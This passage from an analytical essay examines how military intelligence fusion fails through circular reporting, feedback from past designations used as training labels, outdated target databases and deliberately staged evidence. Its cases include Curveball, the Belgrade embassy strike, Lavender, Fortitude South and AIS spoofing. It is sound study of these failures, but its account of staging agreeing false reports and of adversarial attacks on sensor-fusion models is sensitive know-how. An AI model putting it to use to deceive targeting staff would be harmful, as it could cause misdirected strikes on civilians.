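The independence of Britain's evidence is still disputed. The British government published its own claim in September 2002. According to a 2003 parliamentary committee report quoted by Talking Points Memo, a US political news site, the chief of the Secret Intelligence Service told the committee that the claim came from two independent sources, one of which relied on documentary evidence. Britain's signals agency also had intercepts about an Iraqi official's visit to Niger. Lord Butler's official review a year later, in extracts printed by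 the Los Angeles Times (2004), referred to "several different sources" and judged the intelligence credible. It also said that Britain did not have the forged documents when it made its assessment.

An intelligence service can depend on a document it has never seen. The CIA, for example, received the text of the documents before it had the documents themselves. Unnamed sources told the New Statesman that the British intelligence and the report behind the ambassador's trip both originated in Italy and concerned the same Iraqi delegation. Insiders from Butler's inquiry still insisted that the evidence was good. All sides accept that Iraqi officials went to Niger in 1999, and it's quite possible that they wanted uranium, but sources that confirm the visit do not necessarily confirm its purpose.

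### Double counting in sensor networks

Engineers who link sensors into networks call this fault data incest or double counting. Suppose two radar stations are tracking a truck, and each can locate it to within about 10 metres (one standard deviation). Station A sends its estimate to station B, which combines the two and gets a margin of 7.1 metres, which is correct if the stations' errors are independent. Station B then sends the result back to A, which combines it with its own estimate as if it were new, although half of it came from A. After five messages in total and no further measurements, the software calculates a margin of 2.8 metres, when the true margin is 7.3 metres.

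*State Estimation* (2026) describes such exchanges as circular reasoning. It calls an estimate "consistent" if its claimed margin of error is no smaller than its true one, so the radar stations' estimate became inconsistent as soon as B replied. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives three ways the dependence can arise: the sensors share a source of noise, they reuse the same map or prior, or one stream already contains measurements from the other. At least the last applies to the compound, because the model score already includes the intercepted call.

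If engineers know how strongly two estimates depend on each other, they can correct for it exactly. Often they don't. In the 1990s Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann developed covariance intersection for that situation. Each estimate has a position x and a covariance matrix P, which records how large the errors are in each direction and how they vary together. The inverse of P measures how much information the estimate carries. For independent estimates, the correct method adds the two inverses. Covariance intersection takes a weighted average of them:

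P_C⁻¹ = ω P_A⁻¹ + (1 − ω) P_B⁻¹

x_C = P_C [ω P_A⁻¹ x_A + (1 − ω) P_B⁻¹ x_B]

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1, and software usually chooses the value that makes the combined margin smallest. If B's estimate is a copy of A's, averaging the two gives A's estimate with the same margin. For the two radar stations, the margin stays at 10 metres no matter how many messages they exchange. More generally, the method guarantees that if both estimates are consistent, the combined one is too, however they depend on each other.

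Covariance intersection loses precision when the estimates really were independent. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) calls this loss "the price of not knowing the correlation". The radar stations' first exchange justified a margin of 7.1 metres, but covariance intersection always gives a wider one.

Covariance intersection does better when the sensors have different strengths. Suppose a radar places the truck to within 1 metre north to south and 4 metres east to west, and a camera does the reverse. Covariance intersection gives about 1.4 metres in both directions, compared with slightly under 1 metre if the two can be treated as independent. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations*, a 2016 paper on a rival method, says the bound from covariance intersection is guaranteed but can be very conservative.

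A staff could use a similar rule for the compound by raising each likelihood ratio to a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and multiplying the results. The combined ratio can never exceed the strongest single ratio, which is 6, so the probability can never exceed 0.40. The original rule's guarantee doesn't carry over, because it covers estimates with margins of error and not likelihood ratios. A staff that knows nothing about how its four reports are related can justify a probability of 0.40. If it can establish that the image detection is independent of the rest, it can justify 0.67, and if it can show that all four are independent, 0.94.

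*Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends that, where possible, each node instead send only what its new measurement added, not its whole updated estimate. In the example, the allied service would pass on what the neighbour had seen but not its own conclusion that the compound is a headquarters.

### Past designations as training labels

Double counting also happens more slowly, through training. A scoring model learns from examples of command posts. Verified examples are scarce, so most of those available are places that staff have already designated as command posts.

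Suppose staff have designated 100 compounds as command posts, and 67 really are. The designers train a model with all 100 labeled as command posts. On new cases, it flags 80% of the compounds that staff would designate and 10% of those they would not. Measured against the designations, the model has a likelihood ratio of 8, which would make it the best source in a compound's file. But if the model has learned the staff's habits, it flags their mistakes as often as their correct designations. Its likelihood ratio is then 1 among compounds that staff already suspect, which are the only ones anyone nominates, so its flags add no evidence. Testing the model against the same designations could not reveal this.

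Retraining makes the problem worse because high scores persuade staff to designate more compounds of the same type, and the designers then use those designations as labels. The same could happen with the yellow boxes on Maven's video if designers train on the labels that users confirm, since a user clicking in a hurry would record the model's own guess as a human judgement.

Predictive policing programs, for example, use records of past crime to decide where to send patrols, which then produce more records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two neighbourhoods. Each day the program draws a ball to decide where to send the only officer. If he finds a crime there, the program adds a ball of the same colour.

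When both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the program's long-run split of patrols is random rather than equal, and the balls in the urn at the start set the odds. When the rates differ slightly, such as 10% in neighbourhood A and 11% in neighbourhood B, the program ends up sending the officer to B every time.

Crimes that residents report reduce the runaway effect, because the reports arrive whether or not an officer is there. A fair split at those rates would give neighbourhood A 48% of the patrols. Ensign and colleagues' formula gives it 46% if the program weighs residents' reports and police discoveries equally, but only 29% if residents' reports have 5% of the weight. A small but steady supply of outside evidence is therefore not enough to correct the split. The researchers also show that changing the inputs can remove the runaway effect without altering the program.

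Targeting differs from this model in ways that mostly make errors harder to correct. Ensign and colleagues assumed that police record only real crimes, but a target designation can be false. An officer who finds nothing in a neighbourhood goes home, whereas a strike may destroy the evidence that a building was misidentified. Ground searches and captured documents could serve the purpose of residents' reports, but they are scarce. However, a force that keeps watching a compound can discover that it was wrong, while in the urn model no record ever counts against sending police to a neighbourhood.

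### Lavender's training examples

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published Yuval Abraham's investigation into Lavender, an Israeli military system that, according to his sources in Israeli intelligence, marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to the sources' account, as summarised by Fortune (2024), Lavender was trained on data including photographs, phone information, communication patterns and social media connections to recognise the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The training set also included data on some civil defence workers. Lavender then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 according to how many of those characteristics they shared.

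If the designers labelled the civil defence workers as militants, the system would have learned to give higher scores to people who live and communicate like civil defence workers. Checking the system later against the same labels would not have exposed this.

The Israeli military disputes the account. According to The Conversation, it told the Guardian that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". The military described Lavender as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". Its rules, according to a reply reproduced in the AI Incident Database, require analysts to conduct an independent examination before identifying a target. Abraham's sources claimed that early in the war officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence behind the system's choices. Nobody outside the military can check either version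 against the system itself.

There is no public evidence that Lavender's outputs were fed back to it as training examples. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence research institute RUSI, notes that there has been no indication of a process for correcting the model while it is in use. Without such a process, any mistakes in the original examples would remain, but the system would also not be learning from its own output.

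The military's description doesn't remove the problem of circular reporting. A database that cross-references sources will rate a man as more suspicious if he appears in three of them, but the extra appearances aren't independent evidence if two of the sources copied his name from the third.

### A record of ancestry

The shared database in the US process already stores the serial numbers of source documents. To prevent double counting, each item would also need a list of the items it came from, back to an observation that has no earlier source. For the compound, the record would look like this:

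| Item | Came from | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | The man's call | The man on the telephone |
| Human report | The neighbour, who heard it from the man | The man on the telephone |
| Database entry | Intercept and human report | The man on the telephone |
| Model score | Count of calls and database entry | The man on the telephone |
| Image detection | A satellite picture | The picture |

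Software could then group items by origin, count only the strongest item in each group and reach 18 without anyone having to notice the problem. The record for a model score also needs to include the model's training examples. If the compound was on a past target list used to train the model, its score partly repeats that earlier designation.

Software can easily log which features a model read and which documents an analyst had open. Recording how an allied service's informant, such as a neighbour, knew something is harder, because the service may not want to disclose it. Before the Iraq war, the CIA shared details of human sources on Iraq's links to terrorism only with its own analysts, and other agencies worked from vague descriptions. Services could exchange a code for each source instead of a name, so that analysts could tell when two reports came from the same informant. The codes would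 not show when two informants had heard the same rumour.

When a link is missing, the result depends on how the software treats the blank. If a report with no listed parent counts as an original observation, the human report regains its ratio of 4 and the probability rises to 0.89, even though the report originated with the man on the telephone. This is arguably worse than having no record, because the officer would believe somebody had checked for common origins. If the software instead assumes that the report depends on the others, the probability stays at 0.67, which is too low if the neighbour saw the headquarters himself.

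A better design would show the blank and calculate the probability twice, once assuming the reports share an origin and once assuming they are independent. The officer would see a range from 0.67 to 0.89 and the one question that would narrow it, which is how the neighbour knew. Even a complete record would show only that two reports share an origin, and that origin could be fabricated.

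## Combining intelligence of different ages

A record of where a report came from can show that it is independent of other reports, but not that it is still true. For example, a satellite picture may be a sound, independent source and still show a compound that has since changed hands. To judge whether the picture is out of date, an officer needs to know how old it is, but a single report can have five different dates.

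### The dates on a report

Suppose the image detection in the compound's file has this history:

| Date | What it marks | The image detection |
|---|---|---|
| Event | When the thing described happened or was true | Seven years ago |
| Collection | When a sensor or a person captured it | Seven years ago |
| Reporting | When someone issued the report | Last month, when software searched old pictures |
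| Entry | When the report went into the database | Last week |
| Review | When somebody last checked the record | Yesterday |

An image shows a site at the moment of collection, but a human report may be collected years after the events it describes. For example, a defector may describe in June a building he last entered two years earlier. The event date determines how current the information is, and it is also the hardest date to record. Software can add the entry and review dates automatically, but somebody has to ask the defector when he was last inside.

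A fused product can easily lose the event date. If a database has a single "last updated" field, even a spelling correction resets it. A score that a model calculates today gets today's date, however old its inputs are, and so does a summary that a language model writes today from old reports. An officer may therefore see "updated yesterday" on an entry that relies on a seven-year-old picture.

The review date is especially easy to misread because it could mean that somebody compared the record with a new picture, or only checked the format of the coordinates. Analysts looked at the school building in Minab several times after 2019, but no one updated the targeting database, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). A safer display would give the event date for each claim and what the last reviewer checked.

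### How quickly a claim expires

One picture can support several claims that go out of date at different rates. A truck in a building's yard may move within minutes, while the building may keep the same use for years and the same coordinates for as long as it stands. An officer therefore can't judge whether the picture is too old without knowing which claim it is being used to support.

The simplest model assumes that a claim has a constant chance of becoming false in each unit of time. If that rate is λ, the probability that nothing has changed after time t is exp(−λt). For a truck that stays put for half an hour on average, λ is 1/30 per minute, and a seven-minute-old sighting has a 0.79 probability of still being right. A seven-year-old picture of a building that changes use at a rate of 3% a year is about equally reliable, with a probability of exp(−0.21), or 0.81.

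The 3% rate is an assumption. To measure it, a staff would have to revisit a sample of old records and count the sites that had changed. The rate probably differs between sites, since an army that expects an attack may move its command posts every few days. A constant rate also doesn't account for changes that come in groups, such as when a government closes many bases in one year.

### A seven-year-old picture of the compound

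Suppose the image detector finds military vehicles and antennas at 60 of every 100 real command posts and at 20 of every 100 other compounds, which gives the ratio of 3 in the original table. Suppose also that the image is seven years old and the other three reports are current.

With probability 0.81 the site hasn't changed, and the detector's usual rates apply. With probability 0.19 it has changed, and the picture is no more informative than a picture of a random site. One random site in ten is a command post, so the detector would respond to 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.24 of them. The chance of the detection is then:

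- if the compound is a command post now, 0.81 × 0.6 + 0.19 × 0.24 = 0.53;
- if it is something else now, 0.81 × 0.2 + 0.19 × 0.24 = 0.21.

The first figure divided by the second is about 2.6 before rounding, so the image's likelihood ratio has fallen from 3 to 2.6 over seven years, which hardly changes the final probability.

| Picture | Probability that the site is unchanged | Likelihood ratio | Probability that it is a command post |
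|---|---|---|---|
| New | 1 | 3 | 0.941 |
| 7 years old | 0.81 | 2.6 | 0.932 |
| 20 years old | 0.55 | 2.0 | 0.915 |
| No picture | – | 1 | 0.842 |

The calculation is correct. The other three reports alone give 0.84, so the picture's age can't make much difference. But an officer who sees only 0.93 has no reason to suspect that the picture is old.

The result also depends on the other reports being current. If all four date from seven years ago, the staff's 0.94 was the probability that the compound was a command post then. The probability today is 0.81 × 0.94 + 0.19 × 0.10, or 0.78, so about 22 of every 100 such compounds would not be command posts. Software that aged each report separately would calculate 0.89, because it would treat the reports as going out of date independently, although a single change of occupant would make all four out of date.

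The probability also does not show what a changed site has become. A fuel depot and a school both count as "something else", though the officer would regard mistakenly striking the school as far worse.

Taking a new picture helps much more than carefully discounting the old one. If the detector finds nothing military in the new picture, the likelihood ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.8, or 0.5, and the probability falls to 0.73 when combined with the other three reports. A person who sees a playground in the picture has much stronger evidence than the detector's result.

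### Late measurements in tracking

Software that tracks moving objects routinely accounts for the age of its measurements. Each radar measurement has a time stamp, and between measurements the software moves its estimate along the object's expected path and widens the margin of error. Suppose a radar can locate a truck to within 10 metres, and the truck's unpredictable movements add 100 square metres to the variance (the square of the margin) every second. After three seconds without a new measurement, the margin is √(100 + 300), or 20 metres. After 99 seconds, it is 100 metres.

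Sometimes a slow link delivers a measurement after newer ones have arrived. If the truck travels at 15 metres a second and the measurement is three seconds old, treating it as new would pull the estimate towards a point 45 metres behind the truck. The tracker can discard the measurement, but this loses some information. If it has stored its recent measurements, it can instead insert the late one at the time the radar took it and recalculate everything since. A third method needs less storage. It uses the current track to estimate where the truck was three seconds ago, compares that with the late measurement and corrects the current estimate accordingly. Each method needs the time the radar took the measurement, rather than the time it arrived.

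A building in a database usually has no margin that widens with time. Its coordinates don't need one because the building doesn't move, but the label "command post" in the same record looks equally permanent. Tracking errors show up quickly because the radar keeps measuring, whereas months or years may pass before anyone checks what a building is used for. To widen the margin for a building's use, a staff would first have to measure λ.

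US systems do take some account of the age of intelligence on fixed sites. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, relays a CNN report that the Pentagon's target-development platform flagged records that needed rechecking, and that analysts had updated mobile and higher-threat sites first and left fixed ones largely unverified. A Greek account of the same report, Sofokleous10's *CNN* (2026), adds that a flagged site needed a senior officer's approval before staff could put it on the strike list.

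This kind of alert is cruder than a widening margin because it is either on or off, and an approval resolves it without any new evidence. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that senior commanders approved some flagged sites at the start of the 2026 war, and cites anonymous sources who gave "expediency" as the reason.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

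On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, US forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. They had meant to hit the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which supported the Yugoslav military. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, explained the error to a congressional committee in July, in testimony the CIA published as *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999). The CIA had put together the target nomination itself, which it did not normally do, so the testimony is the agency's account of its own mistake.

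The first error was in locating the headquarters and had little to do with the age of the intelligence. The CIA had the street address but needed coordinates. An officer estimated them from three maps, using land-navigation techniques that give only an approximate position, and picked a building about 300 metres from the right one. The CIA reviewed the nomination at three meetings, but nobody asked how the officer had located the building. The file contained no warning about the method, so reviewers at US European Command and the Joint Staff assumed the location was accurate.

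The databases should have caught the mistake. Staff entered the coordinates into several of them to check for embassies, hospitals and other protected places nearby. But the embassy had moved in 1996, and every database that listed it still had the old address, some four miles away. Several databases showing no embassy at that spot would look like corroboration to a reviewer, whether their entries had been copied from one another or had each separately gone out of date. The last check compared the coordinates on the target's data sheet with those an imagery analyst had put in the database. Tenet called this circular, because it could not reveal an error that both contained.

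More recent information included a 1997 report that gave the embassy's correct address, but the embassy was not the report's subject and nobody copied the address into a database. US officials had also visited the new building several times. One intelligence officer, who heard of the nomination by chance, remembered that the headquarters was a block from the chosen building. He called the task force in Naples three days before the strike and again when the aircraft was on its way, though he did not know that the building was an embassy.

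The main map used also had a misleading date. It was a 1997 edition, but it showed the embassy at the location listed in 1992, according to the Department of Defense's *May 10 Background Briefing on China Embassy Bombing*. Anyone who went by the edition would have thought the embassy's position was two years old when it was at least seven. Tenet thought that critics made too much of the map and that accurate databases mattered more, because any city map is out of date the day after publication.

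The ageing model would not have prevented the strike. At 3% a year, a seven-year-old address still has a 0.81 chance of being right, which is too high to cause much concern. A decay rate describes the average record and can't show that a particular embassy has moved. In this case, a call to someone who had been there would have revealed the error.

Tenet told the committee that agencies built their databases to catalogue targets rather than places to avoid. When resources were short, agencies often cut work on maintaining them first, and analysts saw that work as unrewarding. He promised faster updates for critical records and a rule requiring government agencies to report whenever a foreign embassy moved. He also said keeping databases current for cities around the world was impossible.

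### MIDB and MARS

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) runs the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), the main US database of "foundational military intelligence", meaning basic information on other countries' forces and infrastructure. The Los Angeles Times dates it to the 1980s, and an interview in SIGNAL Media's *DIA Developing Order of Battle Capability for Space* dates its design to the 1990s.

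The Los Angeles Times reports that Pentagon doctrine revised in April 2026 still treats MIDB as the authoritative source on installations and as the national database for both target and no-strike lists. One outdated record can therefore put a site on the target list and keep it off the no-strike list.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Defense Intelligence* (2020) that MIDB was "unable to meet current needs". According to the report, people updated its records largely by hand, it could not store everything that forces needed, and hundreds of other military systems connected to it. The DIA planned no significant upgrade while it built a replacement. GAO was examining the replacement programme and did not test how many MIDB records were wrong.

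Former officials' recollections give some idea of how old the records are. One told the Los Angeles Times that in the mid-2010s some targeting data on Syria was 10 or 20 years old. If sites change at a rate of 3% a year, the chance that one is unchanged is 0.74 after 10 years and 0.55 after 20. In 2017, the agencies began updating several thousand outdated targets in North Korea, and the critical ones took more than a year. Both examples come from crises that drew attention to a neglected country, so they may not be typical.

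The DIA began developing MIDB's planned successor, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), in 2018. MARS is meant to take in far more data, including public information, with much less typing. Users asked for a view of how activity at a facility varies over time, which could help analysts notice a change of use. GAO also found risks in the plans for updating records. Only certain organisations may edit particular MIDB records, but the DIA wanted to let anyone in defence intelligence add to or update MARS, and it was unclear how the agency would check the entries. Without checks, a recently updated record might still contain old information.

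MARS does let analysts correct mistakes faster. Its programme head, Kathy Bukolt, told SIGNAL Media that analysts had found hundreds of records containing an error from one faulty source and fixed them 21 hours faster than they could have in MIDB. She could not say how the error had got into MIDB or how long it had been there.

The changeover from MIDB to MARS has been delayed repeatedly. In November 2023, Breaking Defense (2023) reported that MARS would be fully operational in 2025. A year later, Defense One (2024) reported a date of 2026, when Bukolt expected to switch MIDB off. In June 2026 both systems were in use, and the Los Angeles Times described the changeover as years behind schedule. At least two tools in which analysts record remarks on imagery have historically not been connected to the authoritative database, and a 2019 note about the Minab school went into an unconnected tool.

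Since the Minab strike, US Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), citing Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command has also tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike. But Maven cannot correct the authoritative databases. Unless someone changes the record there, the next system that reads it will get the old description without Maven's warning.

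## Deception that gains credibility through fusion

Maven's new ability to flag inconsistencies helps staff find records that have become wrong by accident. It helps much less against an enemy who plants false evidence, because he will try to make the pieces agree.

### One author behind four reports

Suppose an enemy wants an air force to waste missiles on an empty compound, or to hit a building whose destruction will embarrass the air force. His men phone orders from the compound, park old trucks and antennas in the yard, and let a neighbour see visitors in uniform. The resulting reports are all accurate, because a man did pass on orders, the trucks are there, and the neighbour saw what he describes. The scoring model counts the calls and gives the site a high score.

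The software again reaches 0.94, and the conflict measure K is 0. A record of each report's ancestry would expose accidental copying like that behind the Niger claims, but it doesn't help much here either. It traces the intercept to a call, the image detection to a picture and the human report to something the neighbour saw. These are separate observations, all caused by a plan that appears in none of the force's files. The officer sees a nomination with several sources in agreement and no sign that one person could have arranged it.

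The enemy may not need to stage all the evidence. If he plants only the calls, he produces both the intercept, with a likelihood ratio of 6, and the model score, with a likelihood ratio of 2, because the model counts calls. Multiplying the two ratios raises the odds from 1:9 to 12:9, a probability of 0.57.

Honest sources who contradict the planted reports also lose credibility. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning, describes a case in which two witnesses agree and a third contradicts them. All three are equally prone to lie, but the correct calculation gives an 83% probability that each of the first two told the truth and 76% for the third. Those figures are reasonable if the witnesses are independent, but if one person told the first two what to say, the probability for the third should be higher than 76%.

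### A ceiling on agreement

A bound shows how much the possibility of deception limits the evidence. The numerator of the combined likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting all four reports from a real command post, can't exceed 1. Suppose that, when the compound is not a command post, there is a 0.05 probability that somebody has staged a deception that produces all four reports. The denominator is then at least 0.05, so:

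combined ratio ≤ 1 / 0.05 = 20

Odds of 1 to 9 become at most 20 to 9, a probability of about 0.69. Multiplying the separate ratios still gives 144, but that calculation assumes that false reports could agree only by coincidence.

The true probability is usually well below the ceiling, because real command posts don't always produce all four reports. In the example, an intercept, an image detection and a human report each turn up at 60 of every 100 real command posts, and at 10, 20 and 15 of every 100 other compounds, respectively. Suppose the model gives high scores to 60 of every 100 real command posts and 30 of every 100 other compounds, which matches its ratio of 2. The table shows the probability that the compound is a command post as the reports arrive.

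| Reports so far | Reports independent | 5% of other compounds staged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Intercept | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Image detection added | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Human report added | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| Model score added | 0.94 | 0.22 |

In the last column, the third and fourth reports lower the probability because a complete set of signs is more likely at a staged compound than at a real command post. A staged compound always has all four signs, by assumption, while a real command post has all four only 13 times in 100.

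Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same pattern in police line-ups. They took error rates from experiments with witnesses and added a small chance that the line-up was biased, in which case 90% of witnesses would pick the suspect whether or not he was guilty. With a 50% prior probability of guilt and a 1% chance of bias, no number of unanimous witnesses could bring the probability of guilt to 95%. When only one line-up in 10,000 was biased, the probability peaked at five unanimous witnesses, and ten were weaker evidence than three.

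The result for the compound depends on the assumed 0.05. If 1% of other compounds were staged, the probability after four reports would be 0.57, and at 0.1% it would be 0.88. Even the 0.1% rate matters, because only about 9 in 10,000 ordinary compounds would produce all four signs by chance, which makes deception the more likely explanation of a false set. No armed force can count the staged compounds it failed to notice, so it has to estimate the rate by judgement.

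### The invented army of 1944

Before the Normandy landings of June 1944, the Allies used this kind of deception against Germany. Operation Fortitude South presented a fictitious formation in south-east England, the First US Army Group (FUSAG), which appeared ready to invade near Calais. According to English Heritage's *D-Day Deception*, the aim was to reinforce what the German high command already believed.

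This made the task easier. If the combined likelihood ratio is capped at 20, a prior of 0.10 can rise to at most 0.69, while a prior of 0.50 can reach 0.95. These figures come from the compound example and are not estimates of German opinion, but they show why a deceiver gains from choosing a story his audience half believes.

The Allies supplied each kind of German intelligence with matching false evidence. Radio operators sent the traffic that a real army group would produce. Crews set out dummy tanks, landing craft and oil depots, and made vehicle tracks for reconnaissance aircraft to photograph. A handful of double agents, whom Germany believed to be its own spies, sent it reports controlled by MI5, the British security service. *Fortitude South*, a US Army intelligence article hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, adds that the Allies are now thought to have caught or turned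 every German spy in Britain. A German analyst who compared several agents' reports was therefore reading reports from a single source. The Allies were also decoding German messages, so they could check which parts of the story Germany believed.

German pilots recognised almost all the fake airfields and avoided them, but the Germans kept believing in the army group, FUSAG. Pattison writes in *D-Day's Bodyguard* that they still believed in it in August, two months after the landings, and held vital units back from Normandy to meet a second invasion. He credits the operation with saving thousands of Allied lives. The size of that effect is hard to establish, because commanders who already expected a landing near Calais might have kept some troops there anyway.

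### Curveball

A fabricator can also succeed with a single channel if several agencies handle his claims. Curveball was the codename of an Iraqi chemical engineer who said Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, which summarises a US commission's findings, reports that Germany's intelligence service controlled him and never gave the CIA access to him. It passed his statements to the DIA, which issued almost 100 reports based on them between January 2000 and September 2001.

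His claims gained credibility at each stage, although nobody had verified them. The DIA's human-intelligence service saw its role as passing on reports and left the checking to analysts. The analysts could judge only whether his account was technically plausible and consistent with earlier intelligence, and they decided it was both. They called him "credible", apparently meaning that his story was plausible, but a policymaker would probably have thought they meant he was trustworthy.

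The wording of the assessments then became more certain. A December 2000 report cited "credible reporting from a single source" and cautioned that it could not confirm production. In an October 2001 paper, the CIA judged that Iraq was continuing to produce at least three biological agents. A year later, the agencies said with high confidence in a joint estimate that Iraq had biological weapons.

The joint estimate attributed its claim about mobile laboratories to "multiple sensitive sources". Curveball had supplied about 100 reports on them, and three other people had supplied one each. One of the three later withdrew his account. The DIA had warned in May 2002 that another was a fabricator, but it did not recall his report, and analysts used it again. These men need not have conspired with Curveball to tell similar stories, since informants who want something from their questioners can often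 guess what they hope to hear. A practised liar is almost as likely as an honest man to give a hundred consistent reports, so Curveball's later reports added very little evidence.

Pictures of one site contradicted Curveball's account, showing a wall across the route he said the trailers used. Analysts set this aside and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to mislead them. They gave too little weight to the possibility that the evidence supporting his claim was deceptive.

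Doubts about Curveball himself also failed to reach the people who needed them. In autumn 2002, the foreign service's representative told a CIA division chief that Curveball might be a fabricator. The chief considered this unimportant at the time because he assumed that other reporting supported the claim. Officials later disagreed about who had warned whom. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that Iraq had biological weapons and the means to make them. The National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, notes that both main US investigations traced this claim mostly to Curveball. Investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion found no mobile weapons programme, and the CIA recalled Curveball's reporting in May 2004.

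### Ships in false positions

Large ships must carry the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a transponder that broadcasts a ship's identity and GPS position. Tracking websites, traders and governments use these broadcasts. The broadcast contains whatever position the ship's receiver calculated, so a false GPS signal makes the ship report a false position even if its crew has no intent to deceive.

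In *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) looked for false GPS positions among more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. Their software flagged physically implausible reports, such as a ship on land, a speed above 60 knots or a jump of more than 5 km from the expected path. It found 17,936 episodes on 2,663 vessels, totalling about 31,000 hours. The episodes clustered in 31 areas, and at least 22 of these showed strong evidence of false GPS signals. Independent reports or documented earlier incidents supported 13. The researchers could not check positions on board the ships, but they call their count a lower bound because the method misses small displacements and short episodes.

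On 31 December 2024, almost 200 ships in the Gulf of Mexico appeared to jump at the same time along the same north–south and east–west lines. Analysts used this agreement between ships as evidence of a common cause. A system that treated each ship as an independent source would have counted almost 200 sources for jumps that probably came from one transmitter.

The 2026 war with Iran made such errors common around the Persian Gulf. The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf* cites the tracking company Starboard Maritime Intelligence's count of ships with navigation problems since 28 February. On 10 March, *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) reported more than 600 satellite navigation disruptions in 24 hours and false tracks that showed ships sailing straight towards the Strait of Hormuz.

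Much of this signal disruption is probably a side effect of defences against drones and missiles, not an attempt to deceive anyone about shipping. Rigzone's *Ship Signals Erratic as Hormuz Tensions Escalate* describes about 120 vessels that appeared in a circle inland from Abu Dhabi, where they obviously could not be. A false track towards the strait is more likely to mislead an analyst because it is plausible.

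Some ships deliberately falsify their own positions. Raymaker and colleagues identified between 16 and 215 ships under sanctions that had probably done so. A false position keeps a ship's record continuous, whereas switching off the transponder attracts the attention of insurers and ports. People in the port can see the ship, so the false data mainly deceives distant observers who rely on databases, as a targeting staff often does.

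### Adding a second sensor

Engineers have tested whether a second sensor protects a model from manipulation, mostly in software for self-driving cars. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests five models that combine a camera with radar by manipulating one sensor's data at a time. Manipulating the camera data severely damaged both object detection and distance estimates, even at moderate strength. Manipulating the radar data did much less harm, especially to object detection.

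The researchers attribute the difference to how the models use their inputs. All five depend heavily on the camera, and several filter radar readings or give doubtful ones less weight. A second sensor therefore gives little protection if the model relies on the first. The study simulated the manipulation on recorded driving data and measured overall loss of accuracy, so it doesn't show how easily someone could make a model report a particular false object.

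Earlier studies found similar results. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes a 2022 study by Hallyburton and colleagues in which manipulating only the lidar, a laser sensor, compromised all eight widely used perception systems they tested, including those that also used a camera. Other researchers deceived camera and lidar together and evaded every fused detector they tried. *SoK* (2026), a review of 48 papers, lists a 2024 finding by Cheng and colleagues that fusion alone does not provide sufficient protection. These systems combine sensor data within a fraction of a second, while a target file may build up over weeks and people read parts of it. The findings therefore apply best to the file's automated parts, such as a model score that depends mainly on intercepts.

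Zhou and colleagues propose checking whether the sensors agree and relying less on one that appears unreliable, though they did not test this. They note that a manipulated sensor can remain highly confident, and that disagreement alone doesn't identify which sensor is wrong. Checking for agreement also can't expose a deception that covers both sensors.

### When more channels do protect

The argument for fusion is that each extra channel gives a deceiver more to fake and more chances to make a mistake. The compound example supports this. Planting only the calls raises the probability to 0.57, but it falls to 0.24 if the detector then finds nothing military in a new picture (a ratio of 0.5) and local informants don't name the site (a ratio of 0.47).

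The calculation works only if someone counts those two findings. Staff write a report when a picture shows antennas, but they may write nothing when it shows an empty yard. A nomination that lists only supporting reports would contain the intercept and the model score, and the probability would stay at 0.57.

In November 2026, someone faked a tanker's tracking broadcast, and analysts exposed it within a day or so by checking other channels for missing evidence. gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes a supposed Iranian supertanker called Khat Shekan that appeared on MarineTraffic and some other platforms and seemed to pass the US naval blockade. Agreement between those platforms proved little, because they can all display the same false broadcast. But the ship had no permanent registration number or earlier voyages,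 and several other tracking services had no trace of it. FleetLeaks' *Spoofed AIS Tanker Signal Poses as Iranian Ship at Hormuz* (2026), relaying other outlets, adds that satellite images showed no ship making the reported movements.

In Fortitude South, the opposite case, Germany had several channels, but the Allies controlled its spies and wrote the radio traffic it intercepted, and the Luftwaffe could fly few reconnaissance missions to check the rest. More agents would not have helped, since the Allies would have controlled them too. An extra channel protects against deception only if it makes a complete set of false reports less likely. Staff therefore have to ask whether the enemy could have arranged each report, as well as whether the reports agree.

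Analysts also have to keep contradictions in the file. The fake airfields and the wall across Curveball's route could each have led someone to question the rest of the story. An analyst can reasonably suggest that the enemy planted a contradiction, as long as he is equally suspicious of the reports that agree.

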